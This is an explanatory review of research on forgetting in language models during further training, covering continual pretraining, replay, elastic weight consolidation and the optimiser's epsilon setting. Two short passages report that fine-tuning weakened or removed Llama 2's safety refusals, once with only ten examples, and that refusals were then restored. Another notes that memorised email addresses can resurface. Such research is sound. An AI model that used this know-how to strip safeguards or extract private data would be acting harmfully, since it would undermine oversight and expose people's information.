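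How much a model loses depends heavily on the kind of text it is trained on next. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens, the same formula predicts a rise of 1.8 nats after training on mathematics problems, but only 0.17 after Wikipedia articles, which resemble the pretraining text. The benefit of size also varies with the text. Making the model ten times as large halves the formula's middle term for general web text and divides it by more than six for old books. The larger models were also pretrained on proportionally more data, at about 100 tokens per weight, so the formula can't separate the effect of size from that of longer pretraining.

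On average, the formula's predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss, but the error is larger relative to the rise in loss. If the total loss is 3 nats, an error of 0.5% is 0.015 nats, about an eighth of a rise of 0.12 nats. When the researchers fitted the formula only to models with up to 334 million weights, it predicted the loss of the two larger models with an average error of 0.83%.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

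Ramasesh and colleagues found that more pretraining data made networks more resistant to forgetting. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite in models with very long pretraining. They fine-tuned each of several OLMo-1B checkpoints on a collection of helpful and harmless dialogues from Anthropic. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

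Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, the science questions that Kalajdzievski also used. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When the checkpoints were instead trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not lower their scores on that task, but the checkpoints with more pretraining lost more of their older abilities.

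All these checkpoints came from one training run, so the later ones had also reached a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then disturbed the finished models by adding random noise to the weights or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Both raised perplexity on the pretraining text more in models with longer pretraining. The loss in nats must also have risen more in these models, because a given rise in nats adds less perplexity to a model that starts with lower perplexity, as these did.

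In these experiments, more pretraining improves the model before the disturbance but also increases the damage the disturbance does. At first the improvement is larger than the added damage, so the disturbed model gets better too. Later the added damage is larger, and the disturbed model gets worse. The stronger the disturbance, the sooner this happens. Springer and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for a linear model that learns its features one after another.

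OLMo-7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because its pretraining was too short. OLMo-1B had trained on about 2,500 tokens per weight when its decline began, while OLMo-7B had trained on only about 430. If this ratio determines where the decline starts, a model with 7 billion weights would reach that point at about 17 trillion tokens. The study's results for small models support the general mechanism, but none of its results confirm this extrapolation.

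A model pretrained for longer sees each rare fact more times, but these results suggest that fine-tuning may then destroy more of what it learned from those examples. Springer and colleagues measured only average perplexity and benchmark scores, so the net effect on rare facts is unknown.

### Tokens that the new data never contain

Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting in continual pretraining to one part of the network. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, the rest of the network computes a hidden vector h that summarises the context, and the score of token t is the dot product of h with that token's output vector w_t. A function called softmax turns the scores of all the tokens into probabilities that sum to 1. Training then changes the output vectors in these steps:

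1. The gradient for the right token is (p_t − 1) · h, where p_t is the probability the model gave it. A gradient step moves in the opposite direction, so it pulls the right token's vector towards h and raises its score in similar contexts.
2. For every other token in the vocabulary, the gradient is p_t · h. The step pushes that token's vector away from h, because one token's probability can rise only if others fall.
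3. A token that occurs in the new data gets pushes at most positions and a pull wherever it is the right answer. A token that never occurs gets only pushes.
4. These pushes are tiny, since the model already gives such tokens a low probability, but they all point in much the same direction. The optimiser turns them into large movements.

The last step depends on how Adam, the optimiser that AdamW extends, rescales the gradients. Its step for each weight is

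step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight gets the same gradient g every time, m is close to g and √v is close to the size of g, so the step size is close to η, however small g is. If the gradients keep changing sign, they cancel in m but not in v, and the steps are short. The step size in Adam therefore depends more on how consistent the gradients are than on how large they are.

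Suppose a weight in an absent token's output vector gets a gradient of 0.00000003 at every step, and the learning rate is 0.0001. Without rescaling, 1,000 steps would move the weight by 0.000000003. With Adam and the usual ε of 0.00000001, each step would be 75% of the learning rate, and 1,000 steps would move the weight by 0.075, or 25 million times as far.

When the absent token is the right answer in old text, its score no longer fits the context. This can damage the model's recall of a fact even if the new data contain nothing on its subject. Suppose the answer to a question about an obscure botanist begins with an unusual piece of a surname. Further training can disturb the output vector of that piece while the rest of the network still computes a suitable hidden vector. Any new text containing the piece would help keep its vector in place, even if the text doesn't mention the botanist.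 A random code made of ordinary digits is less exposed to this damage because digits turn up in almost any text.

To test the explanation, Han and colleagues repeated the Korean training in six models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing one group of weights at a time. In the five models that trained stably, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without freezing. Freezing the corresponding input weights had almost no effect, which fits the explanation because a token's input vector gets a gradient only when the token occurs. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output vectors, reduced forgetting by 0.4% to 12%.

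The body also contributes to forgetting, more than the paper's title suggests. Freezing the body weights with the largest gradients among those tested reduced forgetting by 26% to 57%. But the models then learned up to 41% less Korean, because much of the new learning happens in those weights.

The amount of forgetting also depended on which tokens the new data lacked. Before training, Han and colleagues counted the positions in the old text where the correct next token appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. With Pythia's vocabulary, these made up 34% of positions for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the loss rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats respectively, and the order was the same in two other models. The Korean figure is inflated because that run used a higher learning rate, which roughly quadrupled the forgetting for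 very little extra learning. Even a quarter of it would be twice the figure for code. The count predicts which data set will cause more forgetting in a given model, but not how much.

The proposed remedy is a change to one number. Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output vectors and left it alone everywhere else. In the example above, this shortens each step to about 0.03% of the learning rate, and the weight moves by 0.00003 in 1,000 steps instead of 0.075. The table gives the rise in loss after the Korean training, with the usual setting and with the larger ε:

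| Model | Usual setting (nats) | Larger ε (nats) | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, at a reduced learning rate | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
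| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The headline range of 39.4% to 67.9% excludes the smallest model, because its training collapsed at the learning rate the researchers would normally have chosen. At that rate, the larger ε made its forgetting worse. In the main runs, the larger ε didn't reduce how much Korean the other seven models learned, but Pythia-410M's results were erratic. Over six repetitions, the larger ε reduced that model's forgetting by anywhere from 5% to 47%, and in the worst repetitions the model also learned less Korean.

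Two other methods worked about as well in most models. One froze the output vectors of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and the other updated a token's vector only when the token appeared in the current batch. This suggests that the benefit comes from holding these vectors still rather than from some other effect of ε.

For tokens absent from the new data, 66% to 81% of the vectors' movement lay along a single shared direction, as one would expect if the same hidden vectors had pushed them all. But subtracting that movement after training recovered less than 5% of the loss. Han and colleagues propose that the model adapts to the drift as it happens, so removing the drift later also disrupts the adaptation.

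The effect is strongest when the new data use a very different vocabulary. In the Korean training data, more than half of Qwen's 151,936 tokens never appeared as the right answer. When the researchers fine-tuned three models on English instructions, the larger ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. Most of the damage from the English data arose in the body of the network.

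### What averages hide about rare knowledge

Han and colleagues sorted tokens by their frequency in the new data, rather than sorting knowledge by its frequency in the old data. The word "because" is absent from most Korean text, so it falls in their most affected group even though it is common in the English the original model learned from. Most of the loss they measured could therefore come from ordinary words. Their results identify one way a model can lose rare knowledge, but they don't measure how much it loses.

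Average loss, like average accuracy, can't provide that measurement. If one token in 10,000 of the test text depends on a rare fact and becomes 20 times less likely, its loss rises by 3 nats, but the average rises by only 0.0003 nats, far less than the smallest change in any of these experiments. Gains and losses also cancel out in benchmark scores, as they did in Kalajdzievski's test on science questions.

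Liao and colleagues came closest to a comparison by frequency when they tested how well GPT-2 recalled names and found a drop in recall that average perplexity did not show. A similar comparison for a current model would group facts by how often they appear in the pretraining data and report how much recall dropped for each group.

Behaviour tied to an unusual context can also disappear without changing an average much. Kalajdzievski gave the Llama 2 chat model 50 harmful requests, each including the opening words of a compliant reply. The original model refused 32 of them. It refused 24 after fine-tuning on the news articles and only 16 after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, although he chose neither data set to weaken its refusals. The sample is small, and he judged the replies by hand. He also cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2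 chat model by fine-tuning it on examples chosen for that purpose.

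## Is forgotten material erased or only hard to reach?

A model that gives a wrong answer after further training may have lost the information behind the right one, or the information may still be in the weights while some other change keeps it out of the answer. Accuracy can be equally low in both cases. The difference matters for rare patterns because a little training can bring hidden material back, while a model that has lost a pattern has to learn it again from data that may contain few examples of it.

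### Savings

Savings measure how much less training a network needs to relearn something than another network needs to learn it for the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885 in a study of his own memory.

Suppose a model learned fifty customers' codes and then trained on other text until it got every one of them wrong. It relearns them in 20 steps. A control model, which had the same training except for the codes, needs 100 steps:

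savings = (100 − 20) / 100 = 80%

The 20 steps would be hard to interpret without the control. If the control needed only 22 steps, the savings would be 9%, and the quick relearning would mostly reflect how easy the codes are to learn. The first model's original learning time can't replace the control, because even if that model first took 100 steps, its later training may have made it quicker at learning any list of codes.

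Neural networks also show savings. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 1987 onwards, including some in which training a network on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

### Scores that collapse and return

Language models can recover surprisingly easily from a collapse in performance. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about these people, which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

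Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the last stage. To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers saved copies of the model at many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% on that other half, and a copy from the end of the stage, more than 60,000 steps later, scored 96%. One invented person's details reveal almost nothing about another person's, so retraining on half of the questions couldn't have taught the copies the answers to the rest.

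Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, performance on a task depends on underlying knowledge and on "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The early steps on new people disrupted the alignment but left most of the knowledge intact. Their analysis of the weights fits this account. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same axes as the earlier question training, but counteracted its changes. Later steps changed the weights along mostly different axes, especially in the layers nearest the input. The collapse also occurred with other optimisers and learning rates, though a lower rate delayed it, so instability at the start of fine-tuning doesn't explain it.

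The facts in this experiment were far from rare, since pretraining covered about 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly 39,000 for each person. The result shows that well-learned facts can survive a collapse, but a fact that appeared in only three documents might not.

Training on a different task can also reverse a collapse. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on eight tasks in turn. The table follows its scores on two of them, a financial test called FOMC and a set of science questions:

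| Most recent training | FOMC | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC (second task) | 71.3% | not yet trained |
| Program code (fourth task) | 37.1% | not yet trained |
| Science questions (fifth task) | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Numerical reasoning (sixth task) | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| Final task (eighth) | 56.4% | 23.9% |

The model is very unlikely to have relearned the financial test from numerical problems. Its score was exactly zero before it recovered, which suggests that the model had temporarily stopped giving answers in the expected form. But its score on science questions never recovered.

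A third experiment is harder to interpret. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model refused all the harmful requests in a test. After training on ten examples that weakened its refusals, it refused none. Training on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, raised its refusal rate to about 99%. But refusing is a simple response that applies to many requests, so ten examples may have been enough to teach it from scratch. Comparison with a model that had no earlier safety training would show how much of the recovery depended on that training.

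A later paper, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), argues that task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If those go wrong, the rest of the answer does too, even though the internal representations remain intact. That would help explain why a small amount of training can both destroy and restore performance.

### How a shared shift can hide old facts

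Palit and colleagues found a case where the same training that hid old facts also brought them back. They trained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers in half between the groups. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new people. Recall partly returned as the model learned them, although the training data no longer included anyone from the first group, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly instead.

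A model's accuracy can collapse even though the facts are still in place. Suppose a model chooses among cities that fall into two halves, and the right answer for one person is Boston, which scores 10. The next-best city in Boston's half scores 6, and the best city in the other half scores 5. If fine-tuning adds 7 to every score in the other half, a wrong city wins with 12. Boston still outscores every other city in its own half, and subtracting 7 from the other half's scores makes it the answer again.

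Palit and colleagues derived the shift from a simplified memory model in which all facts share part of their input. Let α be that overlap and n the number of new facts. The internal representation of a new fact then changes by about

−(1/n) · (its own error) − α · (average error of all the new facts)

Apart from small individual effects, only the second term moves the representations of old facts. In the researchers' simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared part of the errors had 64 times the weight of a single fact's own error. The model therefore learns the new region of answers long before it learns which answer belongs to which person.

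The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less of that length for the parts that distinguish one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, because their distinguishing parts favour wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them and training reduces it, which also makes the old facts easier to recall. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

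The researchers tested this explanation by subtracting the average change in scores from the small language model's answers. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

They also fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B and tracked 422 facts it already knew. When the new facts concerned invented people with random employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall fell and did not recover. The researchers suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not remove it.

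Subtracting one direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no such effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subtraction moves the weights partway back to the original model, which knew all these facts, and subtracting the entire update would restore them all. But the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than partly undo the training. A similar correction by Han and colleagues achieved very little, but it changed only the output vectors. Most of Palit and colleagues' evidence comes from facts chosen to make the shared shift large, and they expect the recovery to be weaker on real data.

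### Memorised text that returns

Adding random noise to a model's weights can also expose text the model seemed to have forgotten. Duan and colleagues (2024) uncovered such "latent" memories this way, according to *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025). The noise contains no information about the text, so a long passage that appears afterwards must come from information already in the weights.

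Borkar and colleagues found that ordinary training can have a similar effect. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on this text. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and searched its output for the addresses. Some addresses appeared, disappeared and came back at later checkpoints. Others first appeared well after the model had trained on them. The researchers call this delayed appearance assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments.

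Later text that shared parts of an address, such as a person's name, triggered most of the delayed cases. The researchers identified 177 of them and repeated the relevant stretch of training without the overlapping text. Only 10 of the addresses then appeared. In a separate test with four addresses, they replaced the stretch with other data from the same collection, and the addresses appeared in only about 36% of the trials. Further training alone was therefore usually not enough to make them appear.

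The gradient rule suggests a plausible explanation: training on text about one John may strengthen features that the model also uses for another John's address, making a weakly stored address likely enough for the model to output. But email addresses are partly predictable, and a model that has just learned a name may be able to guess the rest. The original model didn't produce any of these addresses, but that doesn't rule out guessing, because it hadn't trained on the later text. A stronger control would be a model trained on the later text that had never encountered the address.

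The extraction test also misses some memories. An address can be absent from 25,000 outputs and still appear in response to a better prompt, so part of the apparent forgetting and recovery may reflect small changes near the test's detection limit. The privacy risk is the same either way, because an address that a model doesn't output today may appear after an update on data that doesn't contain the full address.

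### Returning to the same material

Returning to a task repeatedly can make it harder to forget. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a small image network ten tasks one after another. Each task was a yes-or-no question about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Whenever they added a task, half the training examples came from the new task and half from all the earlier ones. They trained the network until it reached 95% on every task so far.

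The amount of retraining that an old task needed fell with each return, roughly in line with a power law. To measure forgetting separately, Davidson and Mozer copied the network before each new task and trained the copy on the new task alone. They described accuracy on an old task after t batches as

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 · α · e^(−βt)

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. α is the initial strength of the memory, and β is the rate at which it fades. An α of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.95. β was smaller the more often the network had returned to a task. The linear model with two weights behaves similarly, because each round of practice on both tasks leaves less damage for the next round.

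Not all of the reduced retraining counts as savings, because the network also became faster at learning new tasks of the same kind. However, the second task strongly disrupted the first, and the first slowed the learning of the second, which did not happen with later tasks. Experiments with only two tasks may therefore exaggerate how badly a network copes with a longer sequence.

When documents repeat in a fixed order, a language model can even begin to recover one before training returns to it. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Pythia model with a billion weights on 100 news articles. They trained it for ten consecutive steps on each article and went through the list five times in the same order. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until training reached about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time training returned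 to the first article, the model had regained more than half of what it had forgotten.

Yang and colleagues measure this with a recovery score:

recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the return) / (highest loss − loss just after the last training)

If the loss on an article is 1 just after the model trains on it, climbs to 3, and then falls to 1.8 before the model trains on it again, recovery is 1.2/2, or 60%.

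The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the other articles on every pass, although the model still trained on each one equally often. It was much stronger in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 160 million, and it kept growing up to the largest model they tested, which had 2.8 billion. It also occurred with lists of up to 200 articles, in models that started from random weights, and in several image models. Slightly varying the text on each pass weakened the effect but did not remove it.

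The articles had no systematic overlap in content, and the model never received two of them together. The researchers think that articles next to each other in the cycle come to have similar effects on the weights, so that training on one also improves the prediction of its neighbours. This fits their finding that training on an article helped the model predict the one before it nearly as much as the one after it. The specific words of the first article must still have been partly in the weights, since its neighbours didn't contain them.

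These conditions are far from ordinary pretraining, where the order is random and a model rarely takes ten steps in a row on one document. The experiment shows that loss on a document can rise without the material being erased, but it gives little reason to expect the loss on a rare document to recover in shuffled training.

### Behaviour that later training never exercises

A model can keep a behaviour that depends on a rare condition through further training in which that condition never occurs.

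The gradient rule suggests why. If the features that recognise the condition stay inactive, the weights leading from them receive almost no gradient. The behaviour also never appears in the model's output, so it causes no error for training to correct. Palit and colleagues observed something similar in their simplified model, where the output weights for the first group's answers hardly changed once the model had stopped giving those answers any probability on the new facts.

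Disuse only partly protects a behaviour, because training on other inputs can change the weights it relies on. Weight decay and Adam's rescaling of tiny gradients can also change weights that the new data hardly use. How long the behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on how much of the network it shares with the new data.

### When the loss may be real

Some forgotten material does not come back. Zheng and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model on ten successive sets of 1,000 factual edits. Its score on the first set fell from 99.8% to 48.7% after four sets and 21.2% after ten, with no lasting rebound. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, old facts whose answers came from the same half as the new ones declined throughout, and removing the shared shift barely helped. This decline seems to be mostly real damage, because the new facts changed the representations and output weights that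 the old ones depended on.

Relearning forgotten material is sometimes no faster than learning it the first time. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network at first showed no savings on the forgotten sums, and the rats in French's account showed none either. But this doesn't prove that the material was erased, because the newer learning may conflict with the old, slowing relearning enough to cancel any advantage.

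A model that recovers forgotten material quickly may be learning it afresh. For arbitrary facts, the best way to check is the one Zheng and colleagues used, which is to retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on the others. If the untouched facts come back too, the model must have retained information about them. This test works less well for a general skill, such as recognising cats, because practice on half the examples can teach a model to handle the other half. For such a skill, the model has to be compared with a control model that never learned the skill but receives the same retraining. Recovery without further training is also strong evidence that the model retained the material. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt was enough to restore lost abilities.

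If the forgotten material is a single rare string, researchers can't retrain the model on half of it and test for the other half, but they can retrain on other strings of the same kind from the same period and check whether the forgotten one returns. They can also compare how fast the model relearns the old string with how fast it learns a new random string of the same length. Membership inference tests and traces of training order in a model's activations can show that something remains, but not that the model could use it to produce the string.

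## What protects old and rare patterns during further training?

Developers can limit how far a model's weights move, mix old data into the new, or penalise changes in the model's predictions on old kinds of text. These methods can greatly reduce average forgetting, but they are less certain to protect a rare pattern. Most rely on a sample of old data, which can easily miss something that occurs once in a billion tokens.

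Other choices help before or alongside these methods. Han and colleagues' change to one optimiser setting needs no old data. How a model first learns a skill also affects how well it keeps that skill. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports that performance right after learning a skill does not reliably predict how well the skill survives later fine-tuning.

### Penalising changes to important weights

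Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value at the end of the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i estimates how much the old answers depend on that weight. It is the average, over old examples, of the squared gradient of the log probability with respect to the weight. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights with a larger F_i.

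In the two-weight model, training on example A ended with weights of (1, 0), and only the first weight affects the answer on A. F is the average squared input, which is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With the penalty, λ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, training on B brings the weights to within 0.01 of (1, −0.75) in about 20 steps. Weights of (1, −0.75) answer both examples correctly, whereas training without the penalty stopped at (0.64, −0.48).

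Because F is an average over the old examples, it gives little protection to weights that only rare patterns use. Suppose A makes up one in 100,000 of the old examples, and the others don't use the first weight. F for that weight is then 0.00001. Training on B quickly moves the weights to about (0.64, −0.48), as if there were no penalty, and then takes more than 200,000 further steps to undo half of the damage. A larger λ would speed up the recovery, but it would also hold the weights that common patterns use so firmly that the model could learn little.

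Estimating F from a sample can also leave rare patterns unprotected. A sample of 10,000 old examples has only about a 10% chance of including a pattern that occurs once in 100,000. If the sample misses it, a weight that only this pattern uses gets no protection. F can also be low for a fact the model is very sure of, because the gradient on that fact is close to zero. A large enough change in the weights would still destroy the fact. These weaknesses follow from the formula, but experiments are needed to measure how much they matter in a large model.

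Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, compared elastic weight consolidation with other methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it on one language task after another and then averaged its scores on all the tasks:

| Method | Five text classification tasks | Fifteen mixed tasks | Fifteen text generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
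| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Mixed replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER (spaced replay) | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

The penalty nearly matched mixed replay on the generation tasks but did much worse on the other two sets. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to keep any old data. Chen and colleagues rate its storage needs as low in their survey, although training a model with 8 billion weights this way means storing an old value and an importance estimate for each weight, or 16 billion extra numbers.

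### Mixing in old data

Replay mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training data. When an update on new data damages an old answer, a later update on old data can correct it, as in McClelland and colleagues' mixed training on penguins and other animals.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured how much old data this takes. They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and continued with either 300 billion tokens of newer English text or 200 billion tokens of German. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so each replayed token displaced a new one. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 nats before the further training. The table gives the losses afterwards:

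| Share of old data | Pile, after new English | New English | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

With 1% replay, loss rose about half as much after training on German as it did without replay, and the model learned German almost as well. Each further increase in replay added less protection, and at 50% the model learned noticeably less German. In a model with about 10 billion weights, 5% replay cut the rise in loss after training on new English data from 0.23 to 0.04 nats, with no measurable loss of new learning. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*,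 similarly conclude that a little replay is a better use of computing power than a larger model, which in turn is a better use than a lot of replay.

The 1% result also suggests why a good average may be weak evidence that a model has kept rare facts. One percent of the German run is 2 billion tokens, and Ibrahim and colleagues replayed the old text in its original order, so the model revisited less than 1% of what it had trained on. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from practising English in general rather than from seeing particular passages again.

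Replaying old text may still help a model recall a fact that the text doesn't contain. If further training has only made the fact hard to reach, practice on similar material can restore access, as it did for half of the invented people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Any old text that contains the fact's tokens can also help keep those tokens' output vectors in place. But if new data damage the weights that store the fact, replaying other old text may do little to repair the damage.

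Replay can improve learning of the new data too. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and only 4 million tokens of a target subject. To match the results of the best share of replay on new target examples, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. They suggest that replay reduces instability at the start of fine-tuning and overfitting to the small target set.

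Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the target data. When three quarters of that data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped. When an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of a large web collection, replay improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. So replay can help a model learn something that was rare in its earlier training, but Kotha and Liang did not measure what it preserved. If developers keep all the new data, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, where ρ is the share of replay. A quarter replay takes a third more steps, and half takes twice as many.

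### How often replay includes a rare fact

Suppose a developer trains a model further on 10 billion tokens, of which 5%, or 0.5 billion, are replayed from the old data. A fact that occurs once per billion tokens of old data would appear in the replay 0.5 times on average. If the replay is a random sample, the chance that the fact never appears is e^(−0.5), so replay would miss about 607 of every 1,000 such facts.

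| Share of replay in 10 billion tokens | Old tokens | Chance of missing a fact that occurs once per billion tokens | Chance of missing a fact that occurs once per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 billion | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.5 billion | 61% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 2.5 billion | 8% | almost none |
| 50% | 5 billion | 0.7% | almost none |

The number of old tokens matters here, rather than their share. In a 200-billion-token run like Ibrahim and colleagues', 5% replay comes to 10 billion old tokens, enough for about ten encounters with the rarer fact, which came up once per billion tokens in pretraining. Those encounters would be about 20 billion tokens apart, which could exceed a small model's learnability threshold by Chang and colleagues' estimates.

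The calculation also assumes that the developer samples from the original data. Kotha and Liang instead drew fresh text from the same kind of source. Such text helps maintain general skills, but it may not repeat a fact that appeared in only three of the original documents. A customer's private code would probably not appear in fresh web text at all.

Developers who know which rare patterns matter can deliberately include them in the further training data. A 100-token passage repeated 1,000 times takes up 100,000 tokens, or a hundred-thousandth of a 10-billion-token run. This can't protect every rare fact, because nobody has a list of them all, but it takes little compute to protect a known warning, exception or unusual behaviour this way.

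Timing can make a limited amount of replay more effective. FOREVER keeps 2% of the examples from each task and trains on them again at growing intervals, modelled on Ebbinghaus's human forgetting curve. It measures time by how far the weights have moved instead of by counting steps. The total movement over the first 24 steps of a task counts as one "day", and replay happens after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. With the same amount of replay on one sequence of generation tasks, the average score was 42.5 for growing intervals, 40.9 for equal intervals and 37.2 for shrinking intervals.

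Feng and colleagues also penalize all changes from the old weights during replay. A penalty weighted by importance, as in elastic weight consolidation, gave almost the same score, 42.7, so their method skips the computation needed to estimate importance.

Better spacing only helps patterns that are in the store. Each task had 1,000 training examples, so the program kept 20. A pattern that occurs in three of the 1,000 has a 94% chance of being absent from a random selection of 20. If one of the three is selected, the model practises it repeatedly, which protects the pattern far more than you would expect from its frequency.

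### Replay with the model's own text

Developers of many open models don't publish the pretraining data, so others can't replay it. A language model can generate a substitute, since it learned to predict that kind of text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before further training and used text from that copy as replay. They trained the model on

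total loss = loss on new data + λ · replay loss

One version of the replay loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Here p is the frozen copy's probability for a token, q is the trained model's probability for it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. If the copy gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 25% and 75%, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.75), or about 0.14 nats.

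On text that the frozen copy generated, the next-token loss and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average. But the next-token loss has noisier gradients because it uses each sampled token as the only right answer. This could matter for an uncertain fact. If the copy gives a person's correct birthplace a 10% probability, only one in ten generated sentences that state the birthplace will get it right, on average, while the KL penalty preserves the 10% whenever the context comes up.

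The researchers first tested the idea on a language model with 2 million weights. It learned four tasks with three-digit numbers in turn: addition, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples preserved all the earlier tasks, whereas accuracy on them collapsed completely without replay. These tasks follow general rules, which even a modest sample of examples can preserve, so a long list of arbitrary exceptions would be a harder test.

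Next they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning improved its mathematics but raised its loss on the old text. The KL penalty prevented most of this forgetting, and it worked as well with generated text as with the real pretraining data. The next-token version was slightly worse.

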